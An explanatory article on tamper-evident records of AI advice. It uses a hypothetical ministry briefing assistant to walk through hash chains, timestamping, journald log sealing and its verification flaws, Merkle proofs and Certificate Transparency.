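# Tamper-evident records of which AI model gave advice and which sources it used

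## What an investigator would need to prove about AI advice

A tamper-evident record lets a later reader detect changes but does not prevent them. The classic paper version is the bound laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, there are no blanks between entries, and a manager or notary may sign it at intervals, so a replaced page leaves traces. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) began from that notebook and asked how to get the same assurance for computer files, which anyone can edit without leaving a mark. Their methods have a newer use in keeping evidence of what an AI system did when it advised somebody.

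Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a document store or the web and gives them to a language model together with the question. The British government's chatbot for the public works this way, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). So does HERMeS, which HM Treasury staff use to search the department's own documents. The advisory pipeline is the whole chain that produces the advice: the model, instructions, document index, retrieved passages and answer.

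A recent British case shows what happens in an inquiry when nobody can produce a record of which tools and sources were used. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police. A paper that the force then submitted in support of the ban cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) sets out the three explanations that Parliament received. On 1 December the chief constable attributed the reference to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he attributed it to a Google search and told MPs that the force did not use AI. Days later he wrote to say that it had come from Microsoft Copilot. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it,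 because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. The police watchdog, IOPC (2026), reported in August that it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. Its inquiry covers far more than Copilot, but a single log should be enough to identify which tool produced the false reference.

### One question through the pipeline

In a hypothetical example, a ministry uses a briefing assistant that gives 400 answers in a ten-hour working day, or one every 90 seconds on average. Each answer draws on eight retrieved passages, for a total of 3,200 a day. At ten in the morning, an official asks the assistant what duty a trading partner charges on imported steel pipe.

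The work on that question began long before ten o'clock, with the index. The invented ministry can follow the steps that the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) described in an October 2025 register entry for its own assistant, Redbox. Software cuts each document into chunks. An embedding model (Amazon's Titan, in Redbox) turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A database stores the vectors for searching.

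When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The database then scores each passage vector $p$ against the question vector $q$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{|q|\,|p|}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After testing, DBT's team set a threshold of 0.65 to keep out irrelevant passages. The ministry's assistant takes the eight best passages and puts them into one text with the question and the operators' standing instructions, which apply to every question. The language model (Claude 3 Sonnet, in Redbox at the time) generates the answer from that text, and the official sees it with citations.

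DBT has since replaced Redbox with a successor that cites its sources down to the page (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). Page citations help a careful reader when the advice is given, but they are weaker evidence a year later because the cited text may have changed. Redbox could also draw on live searches of Wikipedia, where the text may change within the hour.

How much of this evidence survives varies a lot between departments. DBT keeps a copy of every Redbox interaction in its own data store, which staff can access with permission. This is useful, but it means the department that relied on the advice also holds the evidence about it. DSIT, the science and technology ministry, ran a separate version of Redbox for about 2,000 civil servants, including staff at No 10. According to its April 2025 register entry, the system stored users' inputs for 30 days, and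 the team typically released a new version more than once a week. One of the entries under "model version" is just "Gemini", with no version number. If an inquiry opened six weeks after a bad briefing, the user's input would be gone and the software would have changed several times.

### Four faults

Suppose the assistant gives the duty on steel pipe as 15 per cent, a minister repeats the figure in a negotiation, and the true figure is 5 per cent. An investigator would have to consider four faults.

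- Someone substituted the model. The ministry had approved one model, and the server ran another, or an altered version with different weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds). This need not be sabotage, since a supplier might do it to save money.
- Someone changed the standing instructions, say by telling the assistant to prefer the newest passage whatever its origin.
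- Someone poisoned a source, by planting a document with the false figure in the index or by editing a page that the assistant fetches.
- Someone edited the record afterwards. An embarrassed department changes the logged answer from 15 to 5, and the blame moves to the official who drafted the minister's notes.

The advice can also be wrong when none of these faults is present, because language models misread passages and make things up. To the minister, such an error looks the same as one caused by a poisoned source. So an investigator needs evidence that can rule faults out as well as evidence that can establish them, and ruling them out is usually harder.

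### Five questions of proof

Asking whether the log is trustworthy combines five separate questions, and a log can pass on one but fail on another.

1. Is the record unaltered? The entry for ten o'clock should be, bit for bit, the entry that the software wrote at ten o'clock.
2. Is the record complete? If the assistant gave 400 answers and the log holds 399 entries, each of the 399 may be perfectly genuine.
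3. Does the record match the computation that really ran? Logging software may write down the model's name because a settings file contains that name, while the server runs something else. Sealing the entry then preserves a false statement very well.
4. Did the source really contain this passage? The log may hold eight passages with a web address for each, and the owner of a page may deny that it ever carried those words.
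5. Did the source cause the answer? The planted document may be there among the eight passages, and the model might still have answered 15 per cent without it, from another passage or from its training.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a sealed log for the whole life of a model, from training data to incident reports. They propose it because organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved it, since the details are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. They acknowledge that, on the fifth question, their trails give "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". An investigator can use the classical cryptographic tools to answer the first question well and the second in part, but needs different kinds of evidence for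 the other three.

### Hashes, signatures and a chain of four records

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Haber and Stornetta require that a hash function $h$ be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $h(x) = h(x')$. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any length. If one comma in the file changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. The fingerprint also does not reveal the file's contents, so the ministry can hand out hashes of confidential briefings.

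A hash stored next to the record proves little, because whoever edits the record can compute a new hash. A digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone can check with the matching public key, helps detect edits by outsiders. But the ministry holds its own key, so it can edit the record and sign the new version.

The hash chain makes editing more laborious. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so that the hash of record $n$ is

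$$c_n = H(r_n, c_{n-1})$$

where $r_n$ is the record's content and $c_0$ is a fixed starting value. Here are four consecutive records from the ministry, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Time | Answer | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58:30 | Date of a trade meeting | start | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00:00 | Duty on steel pipe: 15% | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 10:01:30 | Summary of a treaty clause | a94b | 03d8 |
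| 4 | 10:03:00 | Names of a delegation | 03d8 | e65f |

Someone now changes 15% to 5% in record 2. An auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets, say, 51c0 instead of a94b and so finds the altered record. If a more careful editor also replaces the stored hash with 51c0, record 3 no longer matches, because it still contains a94b. Correcting record 3 changes its hash, so record 4 no longer matches either. Once the editor has corrected record 4 too, the whole chain is consistent, but its last hash is now, say, 2b77 instead of e65f.

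The forgery fails if somebody outside the editor's reach wrote down e65f, although that value alone does not show the auditor which of the four records changed. Otherwise, the forged chain passes every check. Recomputing 400 hashes takes a computer a fraction of a second, so the work involved does not protect the log. Cutting off the end is even easier, because records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain after record 4 is deleted. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. This is true only if the auditor has the last hash from somewhere else, and their design makes depositing it with an outside service optional.

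A Merkle tree also makes changes to records detectable, but it combines their hashes in pairs. The software hashes each of the four records, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two values into a single value, the root. Any change to record 2 changes the root. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, adopted such trees because checking one document against a chain may take as many steps as there are documents, whereas a tree of $N$ documents needs only about $\log_2 N$ hashes, or nine for the ministry's 400. They still preferred the plain chain for fixing the exact order of entries, as in a laboratory notebook. They suggested using both, with a company chaining its own records and sending the final value to a shared service, which gathers many such values into a tree.

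### Fixing the time

The outside party who writes down e65f should also be able to show when they did so. A trusted timestamp provides this evidence. In its simplest form, a service receives a hash, adds the date and time, and signs the result. The weakness is that the service could sign a false date as a favor to someone.

Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the timestamps to prevent false dates. Each certificate contains the client's hash, a sequence number, the time, and details of the previous certificate, including a hash of that certificate's own link to earlier ones. The service cannot post-date a document, because the certificate would have to include details of requests that have not yet arrived. It also cannot back-date one, because the document's hash would have to appear in later certificates that other clients already hold. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can ask the next client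 in the sequence for their certificate, then the client after that, and so on. By their analysis, the only remaining way to cheat is to prepare a fake chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

They also described a version without a central service. The document's hash seeds a random choice of $k$ other users, who must all sign and date it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of users is corrupt, a cheat has to try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ hashes before one selects only accomplices. With half the users corrupt, the cheat needs about a thousand tries if ten signatures are required and about $10^{18}$ if sixty are.

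Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later demonstrated a collusion attack on the linked scheme, which Haber and Stornetta had designed to withstand a dishonest service. Wide publication is a stronger safeguard. Bayer and colleagues proposed printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would keep on microfilm. They also corrected the 1991 paper's mistake about ageing hash functions. When a function is about to become unsafe, the owner can renew an old timestamp under a newer one, but must submit the document together with its certificate, because someone who can find two documents with the same hash could otherwise attach the certificate to the wrong one. A ministry that keeps its briefings for decades would have to renew their timestamps more than once.

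A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain moment, but not whether anyone altered it before then. If the ministry sends out its last hash once a day at close of business, someone has up to ten hours to rewrite the morning's entries undetected. Sending it every hour cuts that to one hour and about 40 records. Haber and Stornetta saw another advantage of early sealing in the case of a company with a few incriminating papers among thousands. If the company timestamps every document on the day it is created, then by the time anyone knows which ones are damaging and how they would need to change, it is too late to change them. Similarly, at ten in the morning the steel-pipe briefing was one routine answer out of 400. Early sealing also exposes the later destruction of an entry, because the entry's hash remains in the sealed log, but it can't reveal an answer that the software never logged.

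### Detecting a change and preventing one

All these techniques detect tampering but do not prevent it. Someone with enough access to the ministry's server can still overwrite record 2 or wipe the disk. The hash that an outsider holds will then show only that the surviving log is not the original, because nobody can recover a briefing from a 256-bit hash. Preventing such a loss takes other measures, such as tight control over who can write to the log, storage that blocks overwriting, and copies held by other parties.

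In the case behind the Birmingham inquiry, a police officer took handwritten notes of the call with Dutch police on which the force relied heavily. Someone had destroyed the notes by the time the Home Affairs Committee wanted to know what the Dutch had said. A timestamped hash of a scan would have proved that the notes existed on the day of the call and exposed any rewritten version, but the committee would still have needed a copy to read them.

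## Sealed logs on a machine that is later broken into: the Linux journal

The ministry's hash chain protects entries only up to the last hash that someone outside copied. Anyone who takes over the server can rewrite the entries added since then. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) looked for a way to protect those entries with very little outside help. An untrusted machine, U, keeps the log and only occasionally contacts a trusted machine, T. U is probably secure at first, but an intruder may later take it over. They wanted to stop that intruder from reading the earlier entries, and from changing or deleting them without T detecting it at the next contact.

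No scheme can do much more than that. After the takeover, the intruder controls what U logs, and sealing, like the hash chain, can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. With a fast, reliable link between the machines, U could send each entry as it wrote it, and the scheme would be unnecessary. The ministry's server is online all day, so it should probably send entries this way and use sealing for those it has not yet sent.

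### A new key every quarter of an hour

Schneier and Kelsey wanted a property that cryptographers call forward security, which means that stealing today's key does not help anyone forge yesterday's records. Their scheme uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a record and a secret key. Nobody can make a valid tag without the key, but unlike with a digital signature, anyone who can check a tag can also make one.

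1. U and T share a secret starting key, $k_0$. T keeps it, and U will soon erase its own copy.
2. To write entry $j$, U encrypts the data under a key derived from $k_j$ and adds the result to a hash chain, whose latest value is $Y_j$.
3. U computes the tag $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_j}(Y_j)$. Since $Y_j$ depends on every earlier entry, this one tag vouches for all of them.
4. U computes the next key, $k_{j+1} = H(k_j)$, and erases $k_j$.

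Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds $k_{j+1}$ cannot recover $k_j$. T can compute all the keys in order from $k_0$ and check every tag.

Truncation, or cutting entries off the end of a log, needs a separate defence because the remaining entries are all genuine. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, U finishes each log with a closing entry and then erases the last key. An intruder who cuts a log back to entry 100 would need the key for entry 101 to write a new closing entry, but U has already erased that key.

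Many Linux machines have included software for a variant of this since 2012. The logging service journald, part of the systemd suite that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, can seal its logs once an administrator has set up the keys. It changes keys at fixed intervals, called epochs, instead of after every entry. At the end of each epoch, by default 15 minutes, journald tags the epoch's records, derives the next key and erases the old one. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine. The key generator, designed by Marson and Poettering, lets anyone with the verification key compute the key for any epoch directly, so an auditor can check one afternoon's logs without first deriving a year's worth of keys.

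Suppose the ministry sets up sealing at 08:00 and somebody breaks in at 14:07.

| Epoch | Key | Position at 14:07 | Answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 to 10:00 | $k_0$ to $k_7$ | Erased | 80 |
| 10:00 to 10:15 (steel pipe) | $k_8$ | Erased | 10 |
| 10:15 to 14:00 | $k_9$ to $k_{23}$ | Erased | 150 |
| 14:00 to 14:15 | $k_{24}$ | In the intruder's hands | 5 |
| After 14:15 | $k_{25}$ onwards | The intruder can derive them | None |

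Any change to the first 240 answers can be detected. But the intruder holds the key that will seal the five answers the assistant gave from 14:00:00 to 14:06:00, and so can change those undetected. With one-minute epochs, the intruder could change at most one answer this way.

An auditor can easily overlook this unprotected tail. In the December 2024 Debian bug report *journald: Error when rotating logs*, a user posted the checking program's output for a real log. The output begins with "PASS" and shows only on the next line that the final six minutes of entries were not sealed.

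The table also depends on the investigator knowing when the intruder broke in. Schneier and Kelsey warned that a careful attacker could leave the real break-in out of the log and add entries for a fake one hours later. If the real break-in was at 11:07 and the log shows one at 14:07, the investigator will trust three hours of records that the intruder could have invented. The time of the break-in therefore has to come from other evidence, such as network records held elsewhere.

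### Three ways past the checking program

Dörre and Ottenhues (2025), in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three flaws that had been in the code since 2012. Each made the checking program accept a log it should have rejected. An intruder could exploit any of them without breaking the MAC or recovering an erased key.

The most serious flaw allowed an intruder to forge entries for any time in the past. The program checked that no key had sealed entries from after its own epoch, but not that no key had sealed entries from before it. So the intruder who arrives at 14:07 can remove the seal of 10:15 and every later one, change the duty on steel pipe in the ten o'clock answer from 15 to 5 per cent, and seal the whole stretch again with $k_{24}$. The program approves the result because the new tag is valid and all the entries are older than 14:15, even though $k_{24}$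 only came into use at 14:00. The attack fails against Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, where each key belongs to one numbered entry and T checks the log from the beginning. journald's designers tied keys to the clock so that people could verify excerpts, so the checking program must confirm that entries come from neither before nor after their key's epoch.

Truncation worked because journald wrote no seal for an epoch when the machine logged nothing. The program accepted every missing epoch as a quiet spell, even if an intruder had deleted its entries. At 14:07 the intruder could delete the last seal and its ten answers, along with the five unsealed answers, and let logging resume under $k_{24}$. This only works from the end of the log because the seals are numbered consecutively. To remove the steel-pipe answer this way, the intruder would have to delete 165 answers, leaving a four-hour gap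 during a working day that would look odd.

The third flaw allowed an intruder to hide entries without deleting them. A journal file contains indexes that let a reader quickly find all the entries from one service. journald has to update these indexes as the log grows, so its MACs do not cover them. The checking program tested them separately, but not thoroughly enough. An intruder could remove the steel-pipe answer from the briefing assistant's index and leave the entry in the file, correctly sealed. An investigator who asked for that service's entries would not see it, and the check would still pass. Most people filter a server's log when they read it, so this attack seems more practical than its technical description suggests.

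Systemd 255, released in December 2023, included two fixes. The checking program now also rejects entries older than the key's epoch. journald now accounts for every epoch in its seals, including empty ones, and the program rejects a log with a missing epoch.

The truncation fix is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues proposed, because journald still writes an extra seal whenever it stops, for instance when the server reboots. If the ministry's server restarts at 13:50, that seal alone accounts for the epoch that began at 13:45. An intruder at 14:07 can then delete the six answers given between the restart and 14:00, and the log will still pass verification. Dörre and Ottenhues published a patch for the hidden entries, but they do not report that systemd adopted it.

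### What a secure log would have to guarantee

Until then, journald's only statement of its security was a line in the manual saying that sealing "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration". Dörre and Ottenhues replaced it with a formal definition, written as a game between an attacker and a challenger who plays both the server and the auditor. The attacker first submits any messages they like, with times that never run backwards, and sees the resulting log after each one. During some epoch $b$ the attacker breaks in and receives everything on the machine, including the current key. They then hand over a log $J^*$ in place of the real one, $J$. The attacker wins if

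$$V(J^*, b-1) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Q(J^*, b-1) \neq Q(J, b-1)$$

where $V$ is 1 if the log passes the check for all epochs up to $b-1$, and $Q$ is the list of messages that a reader would see for those epochs. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. The full name is forward-secure existential unforgeability under chosen log message attacks, or FS-EUF-CLMA.

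The definition compares what a reader sees, so an attacker wins by deleting a message as well as by forging one. It excludes epoch $b$ itself, because the attacker holds the key for that epoch. In the ministry's case $b$ is 24, and the guarantee does not cover the five answers after 14:00.

Dörre and Ottenhues proved that a repaired version of the scheme meets this definition. The repaired version marks the last seal of each epoch as final, and the checking program requires a final seal for every epoch. If an attacker still won, the winning log could not be just a shortened copy of the real one, because a final seal would be missing. It would have to contain a sealed block that the server never produced, with a valid tag from an erased key. An attacker who could make such a tag could break the underlying MAC, which cryptographers have good reason to think infeasible.

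The proof treats a journal as a plain list of messages, without the indexes that made it possible to hide entries. The code in systemd 255 also doesn't exactly match the scheme in the proof, as the restart example shows. So the proof is good evidence for the design, but an auditor still has to find out which program wrote the log and which one checked it.

### A disputed finding and a little-used feature

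The systemd developers reportedly denied that any of the flaws was a security vulnerability. The US government's vulnerability database includes this reported denial in its page on the hidden log entries, NIST's *CVE-2023-31437* (2023), and marks the flaws as disputed. Dörre and Ottenhues wrote to the project's security contact in January 2023, and the replies stopped in March. In June they published an earlier version of the work, *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. They asked for the developers' reasoning and got no answer, although the project later accepted two of their fixes.

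The denial has some merit in the case of truncation. *are you using journalctl FSS consistency checks?*, a message to developers of the Linux distribution Fedora, said that sealing should prevent unnoticed modification but "probably not deletion of logs". SUSE, another distributor, rated the truncation flaw as low severity, partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the machine. That reasoning fits this flaw badly, though it is sensible for most others, because the only purpose of sealing is to protect the log from someone who already has those privileges. The flaw that allows forged entries seems to break the manual's promise however it is read.

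The response may have been muted partly because hardly anyone used sealing. When Fedora's systemd packager asked who did, the only reply came from someone who had tried it once, according to Jędrzejewski-Szmek in *Drop forward-secure-sealing code from sd-journal and tools*. Fedora then left sealing out, partly to remove a cryptographic library that the rest of systemd no longer needed. In *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal*, from July 2023, Jędrzejewski-Szmek proposed retiring it from systemd altogether. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, common on corporate servers, also builds systemd without that library, according to a Red Hat issue report, so its administrators cannot simply switch sealing on.

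Debian is also widely used, and its version 12 still ships systemd 252, which predates the fixes. Debian rates the forged-entries problem "unimportant" on its tracker page, *CVE-2023-31439*, which lists every current release as vulnerable. That list seems to be out of date, because Debian 13 ships systemd 257, which came well after the fix.

The ministry could still check old logs for forgery by copying journals written by version 252 to a machine with version 255 or later and verifying them there. This works because the forgery fix is in the checking program, and journald never sealed old entries with a newer key in normal operation. A ten o'clock answer forged with the 14:00 key would now fail. This does not help with truncation, because the older journald never wrote seals for empty epochs, so a night with no entries looks the same as one whose entries were deleted.

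### Sealing each entry at once

Sealing every entry as it is written would leave almost nothing exposed at 14:07. But speed is a problem, at least for logs of system calls, the requests that programs constantly make to the operating system. Investigators use these logs to reconstruct how an intruder got in. Fast loggers queue the records before writing them out, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough can alter those still in the queue.

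*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger that computes each tag inside the operating system's kernel as the event happens and immediately replaces the key. The researchers tested it on a virtual machine with 36 logical processor cores against QuickLog2, the fastest earlier design of this kind. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower under more ordinary loads.

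The amount of data lost matters more to an investigator. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2 dropped between 31 and 98 per cent of the log data, while Nitro dropped at most 2.2 per cent. If the logger drops a record before tagging it, there is no gap in the seals, so a log missing most of its records could pass every check.

Most of the improvement came from redesigning the whole logger. When Zhao and colleagues added the same cryptography to a fast logger without seals, eAudit, eAudit lost 10 to 52 per cent of its data. Nitro gives each processor core its own key, so cores do not wait for one another, and moves data out of memory less often. It also shrinks the records. In a test that simulated a mail server, they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux tool.

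Zhao and colleagues also found a truncation attack on KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder can delete recent entries and put back an older tag that matches what is left. QuickLog2 avoids this by keeping a single running tag for the entire log, but one altered entry makes the whole log fail verification without showing where the change is. Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of its running tag, so the auditor can find the last saved tag that still matches and trust everything before it.

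The ministry's log is far too small for any of this to be a problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median delay of about 48 microseconds per event for a tamper-evident log of an AI agent's actions. At that rate, logging the ministry's 400 daily answers and 3,200 retrieved passages as separate events would add less than a fifth of a second a day. Like Schneier and Kelsey, Bindschaedler and colleagues promise nothing about entries written after a break-in. Bindschaedler and colleagues also do not promise that every event reaches the recorder.

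### An operator who kept the first key

All these schemes assume that the machine's owner was honest until the break-in. In the ministry's case, an official is the person most likely to want a different ten o'clock answer, and the ministry generated $k_0$. If its administrators kept a copy, they can derive $k_8$, change 15 per cent to 5, and seal the altered entry with the correct key for that time. They can do the same for every later epoch, and even a perfect checking program would accept the result. An administrator who planned ahead could have the software log false answers from the first morning and would not need to alter anything later.

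A copy of a key may also survive by accident. Dörre and Ottenhues note that secure erasure is hard to guarantee and is itself a subject of research. If the ministry's backup system saves an image of the server's disk at 09:00, the image may contain $k_4$, from which anyone can derive every later key.

Giving the verification key to an outside auditor solves only part of this problem, because a MAC key that checks tags can also make them, so the auditor could forge entries too. If the ministry and the auditor disputed an entry, a valid seal would show only that one of them had made it. With a signature scheme that uses evolving keys, the auditor could not forge entries, because the key that checks a signature cannot create one. The ministry would still hold the first signing key, however, and could forge entries with it.

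As a partial remedy, Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines regularly exchange their latest chain values and write them into each other's logs. Anyone rewriting one log would then have to rewrite the others too. This only helps if some of those machines are beyond the operator's control. For the same reason, Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, relies on outsiders to check the log operators.

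## Certificate Transparency and the unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1

When a browser opens a secure website, the site identifies itself with a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its public key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browser makers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Any trusted CA can sign a certificate for any name, so one careless or compromised CA puts every site at risk.

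In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and on 10 July used its systems to issue a certificate for Google's sites. Investigators later identified about 300,000 Gmail users in Iran as the main target. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July but did not disclose it, and the certificate came to light only on 28 August, seven weeks after it was issued. Chrome could recognise it as false because Google had built a list of its own genuine keys into the browser. That list did not protect Yahoo or Mozilla, whose names also appeared on false certificates. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates in total, and DigiNotar could not guarantee that it had revoked them all. It went bankrupt that September.

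Nobody outside DigiNotar had a full list of the certificates it had signed, and the company could not rely on its own records because the intruder had controlled its machines. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified a system of public logs that would hold every new certificate. A CA can still issue a false certificate, but the owner of the name can find it in the logs.

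### What a signed timestamp promises

Getting a certificate into the logs and checking it there involves several parties.

1. The submitter, usually the CA, sends a draft of the certificate to two or more logs before issuing it.
2. Each log's operator immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is conventionally 24 hours.
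3. The CA copies the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the operators' signatures on the timestamps and rejects a certificate that lacks them. It does not contact the logs, so the page loads no more slowly.
5. Monitors download every new entry and look for the names they are responsible for. A bank, for instance, looks for certificates in its own name that it never ordered.
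6. Auditors collect timestamps and ask the operators to prove that the promised entries are in the logs.

Chrome has required timestamps for all new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025.

The timestamp shows that the owner of the name has had, or will soon have, a chance to object to the certificate, not that the certificate is legitimate. Laurie and colleagues point out that the owner may never look, or that the CA may refuse to revoke the certificate. Their design does make it hard for a CA to disown an entry, because a log operator may accept only certificates that lead back to a known CA. A CA that signs a false draft certificate is also as much at fault as if it had issued the final one.

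The merge delay leaves a window in which someone can use a false certificate before any monitor can see it. A day is much shorter than DigiNotar's seven weeks, provided that the operator keeps its promise. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) reports a formal analysis using Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols. The analysis tested whether, after a browser has accepted a certificate, anyone who looks for it in one of its logs will find the entry. This holds once the merge delay has passed if the operators are honest, but it fails if they are dishonest, so outsiders need some way to check them.

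### Proofs on a tree of seven records

Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the logging machine could be trusted until somebody broke into it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats the operator as untrusted from the first entry. The operator has to prove on demand that a particular event is in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Laurie and colleagues adopted nearly the same hash tree for certificates.

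Take the Merkle tree of the ministry's four records from the morning of the steel-pipe briefing and add the next three. With $h_i$ for the hash of record $i$ and $R_7$ for the root, it looks like this:

```
                  R7
              /        \
         h1234          h567
         /   \          /   \
      h12     h34    h56     h7
      / \     / \    / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4 h5  h6
```

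The seventh record has no partner, so the software pairs its hash with $h_{56}$ one level up. Before hashing, it puts a 0 in front of each record and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose an investigator has the steel-pipe answer, record 2, and the root $R_7$ with the ministry's signature. The ministry supplies three more hashes: $h_1$, $h_{34}$ and $h_{567}$. The investigator hashes the record to get $h_2$ and then works upwards:

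$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \quad R_7 = H(h_{1234}, h_{567})$$

If the result equals the signed root, the record is in the tree. If someone has changed 15 per cent to 5 in the answer, $h_2$ is different, and nobody can feasibly find other hashes that produce the same root. The investigator never sees the other six records.

The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, or $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes for $n$ records. If the ministry logs each of its 400 daily answers and 3,200 retrieved passages as a separate record, it makes 3,600 records a day, or 1,314,000 a year. That number lies between $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$, so after one year a proof needs at most 21 hashes, which take up 672 bytes at 32 bytes each. After ten years it would need at most 24 hashes.

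A consistency proof compares two versions of the log. Say an auditor wrote down the root when the log held three records, $R_3 = H(h_{12}, h_3)$, and comes back when it holds seven. The ministry supplies $h_{12}$, $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{567}$. The auditor combines $h_{12}$ and $h_3$ and checks the result against the old root. Then the auditor uses the same two hashes, together with $h_4$ and $h_{567}$, to compute the new one:

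$$h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \quad R_7 = H(h_{1234}, h_{567})$$

If both roots match, the first three records are the same in both versions. If someone edited record 2 between the visits, no single value of $h_{12}$ gives both roots, because the old value gives the old root and the edited value gives the new one. The maximum is one hash more than for inclusion, so the ministry's auditor would need at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, for a full year's log.

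In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. At the slower rate, it would log the ministry's daily records in about two seconds.

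Their design also defends against hidden entries of the kind later found in journald. Each record can have a label, such as "tariffs", and each node of the tree shows whether any record below it has that label. The hashes cover the labels too. When an auditor asks for all the tariff records, the operator returns them along with the labels of the branches it omitted, so the auditor can see that nothing relevant is missing. This works only if whoever adds a record labels it correctly. The same method lets an operator delete old records by agreed rules and prove that no others were deleted, which would suit a department that has to erase users' questions after 30 days.

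Short proofs matter because auditors have to request and check them. Crosby and Wallach wrote that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", and an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can alter the events beneath it without being caught.

### Two histories for two readers

All of these proofs start from a signed root, and a dishonest operator can sign two different roots. In a split view, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people. The ministry could show its own auditor a log in which the ten o'clock answer was 15 per cent, and show a parliamentary inquiry one in which it was 5 per cent. Both versions are append-only, so every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds within each.

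The two readers would discover the fraud if they compared roots. Two signed roots with different hashes for a log of the same size are proof of misconduct that the operator cannot deny. Laurie and colleagues called this comparison gossip and expected everyone who used the logs to do it, but they left the method to a later document. Comparing roots is harder when people communicate through the system they are trying to check. *Fortress* (2026) describes this problem in messaging services, where a server that shows Alice and Bob different records can also intercept the messages in which they would compare them. An inquiry that reads the ministry's log through the ministry's own network has a similar problem, although its members can compare roots by telephone.

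Witnesses compare roots in advance. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness takes each new root from the log's operator, checks a consistency proof against the last root it signed, and signs the new one only if the log has added entries without changing earlier ones. It needs to keep only one root per log and never reads the entries. A single honest witness can show that the history it has seen was append-only, but a reader should require signatures from several witnesses to rule out a split view.

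The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose readers of the ministry's log accept a root only if four of five named witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the ministry would need at least three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting histories signed. If three signatures were enough, two groups might share only one member, and a single dishonest witness could be enough for the fraud. In general, two groups of $N$ from a pool of $M$ share at least $2N - M$ members. Requiring four signatures makes the log more fragile, since readers would have no root they could accept if two witnesses went offline.

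Sigsum, a public log for signed checksums, builds on this from the start. Its designers assume that an attacker controls the log itself and a few of the witnesses. They consider Certificate Transparency's reliance on gossip and after-the-fact checks one of its drawbacks.

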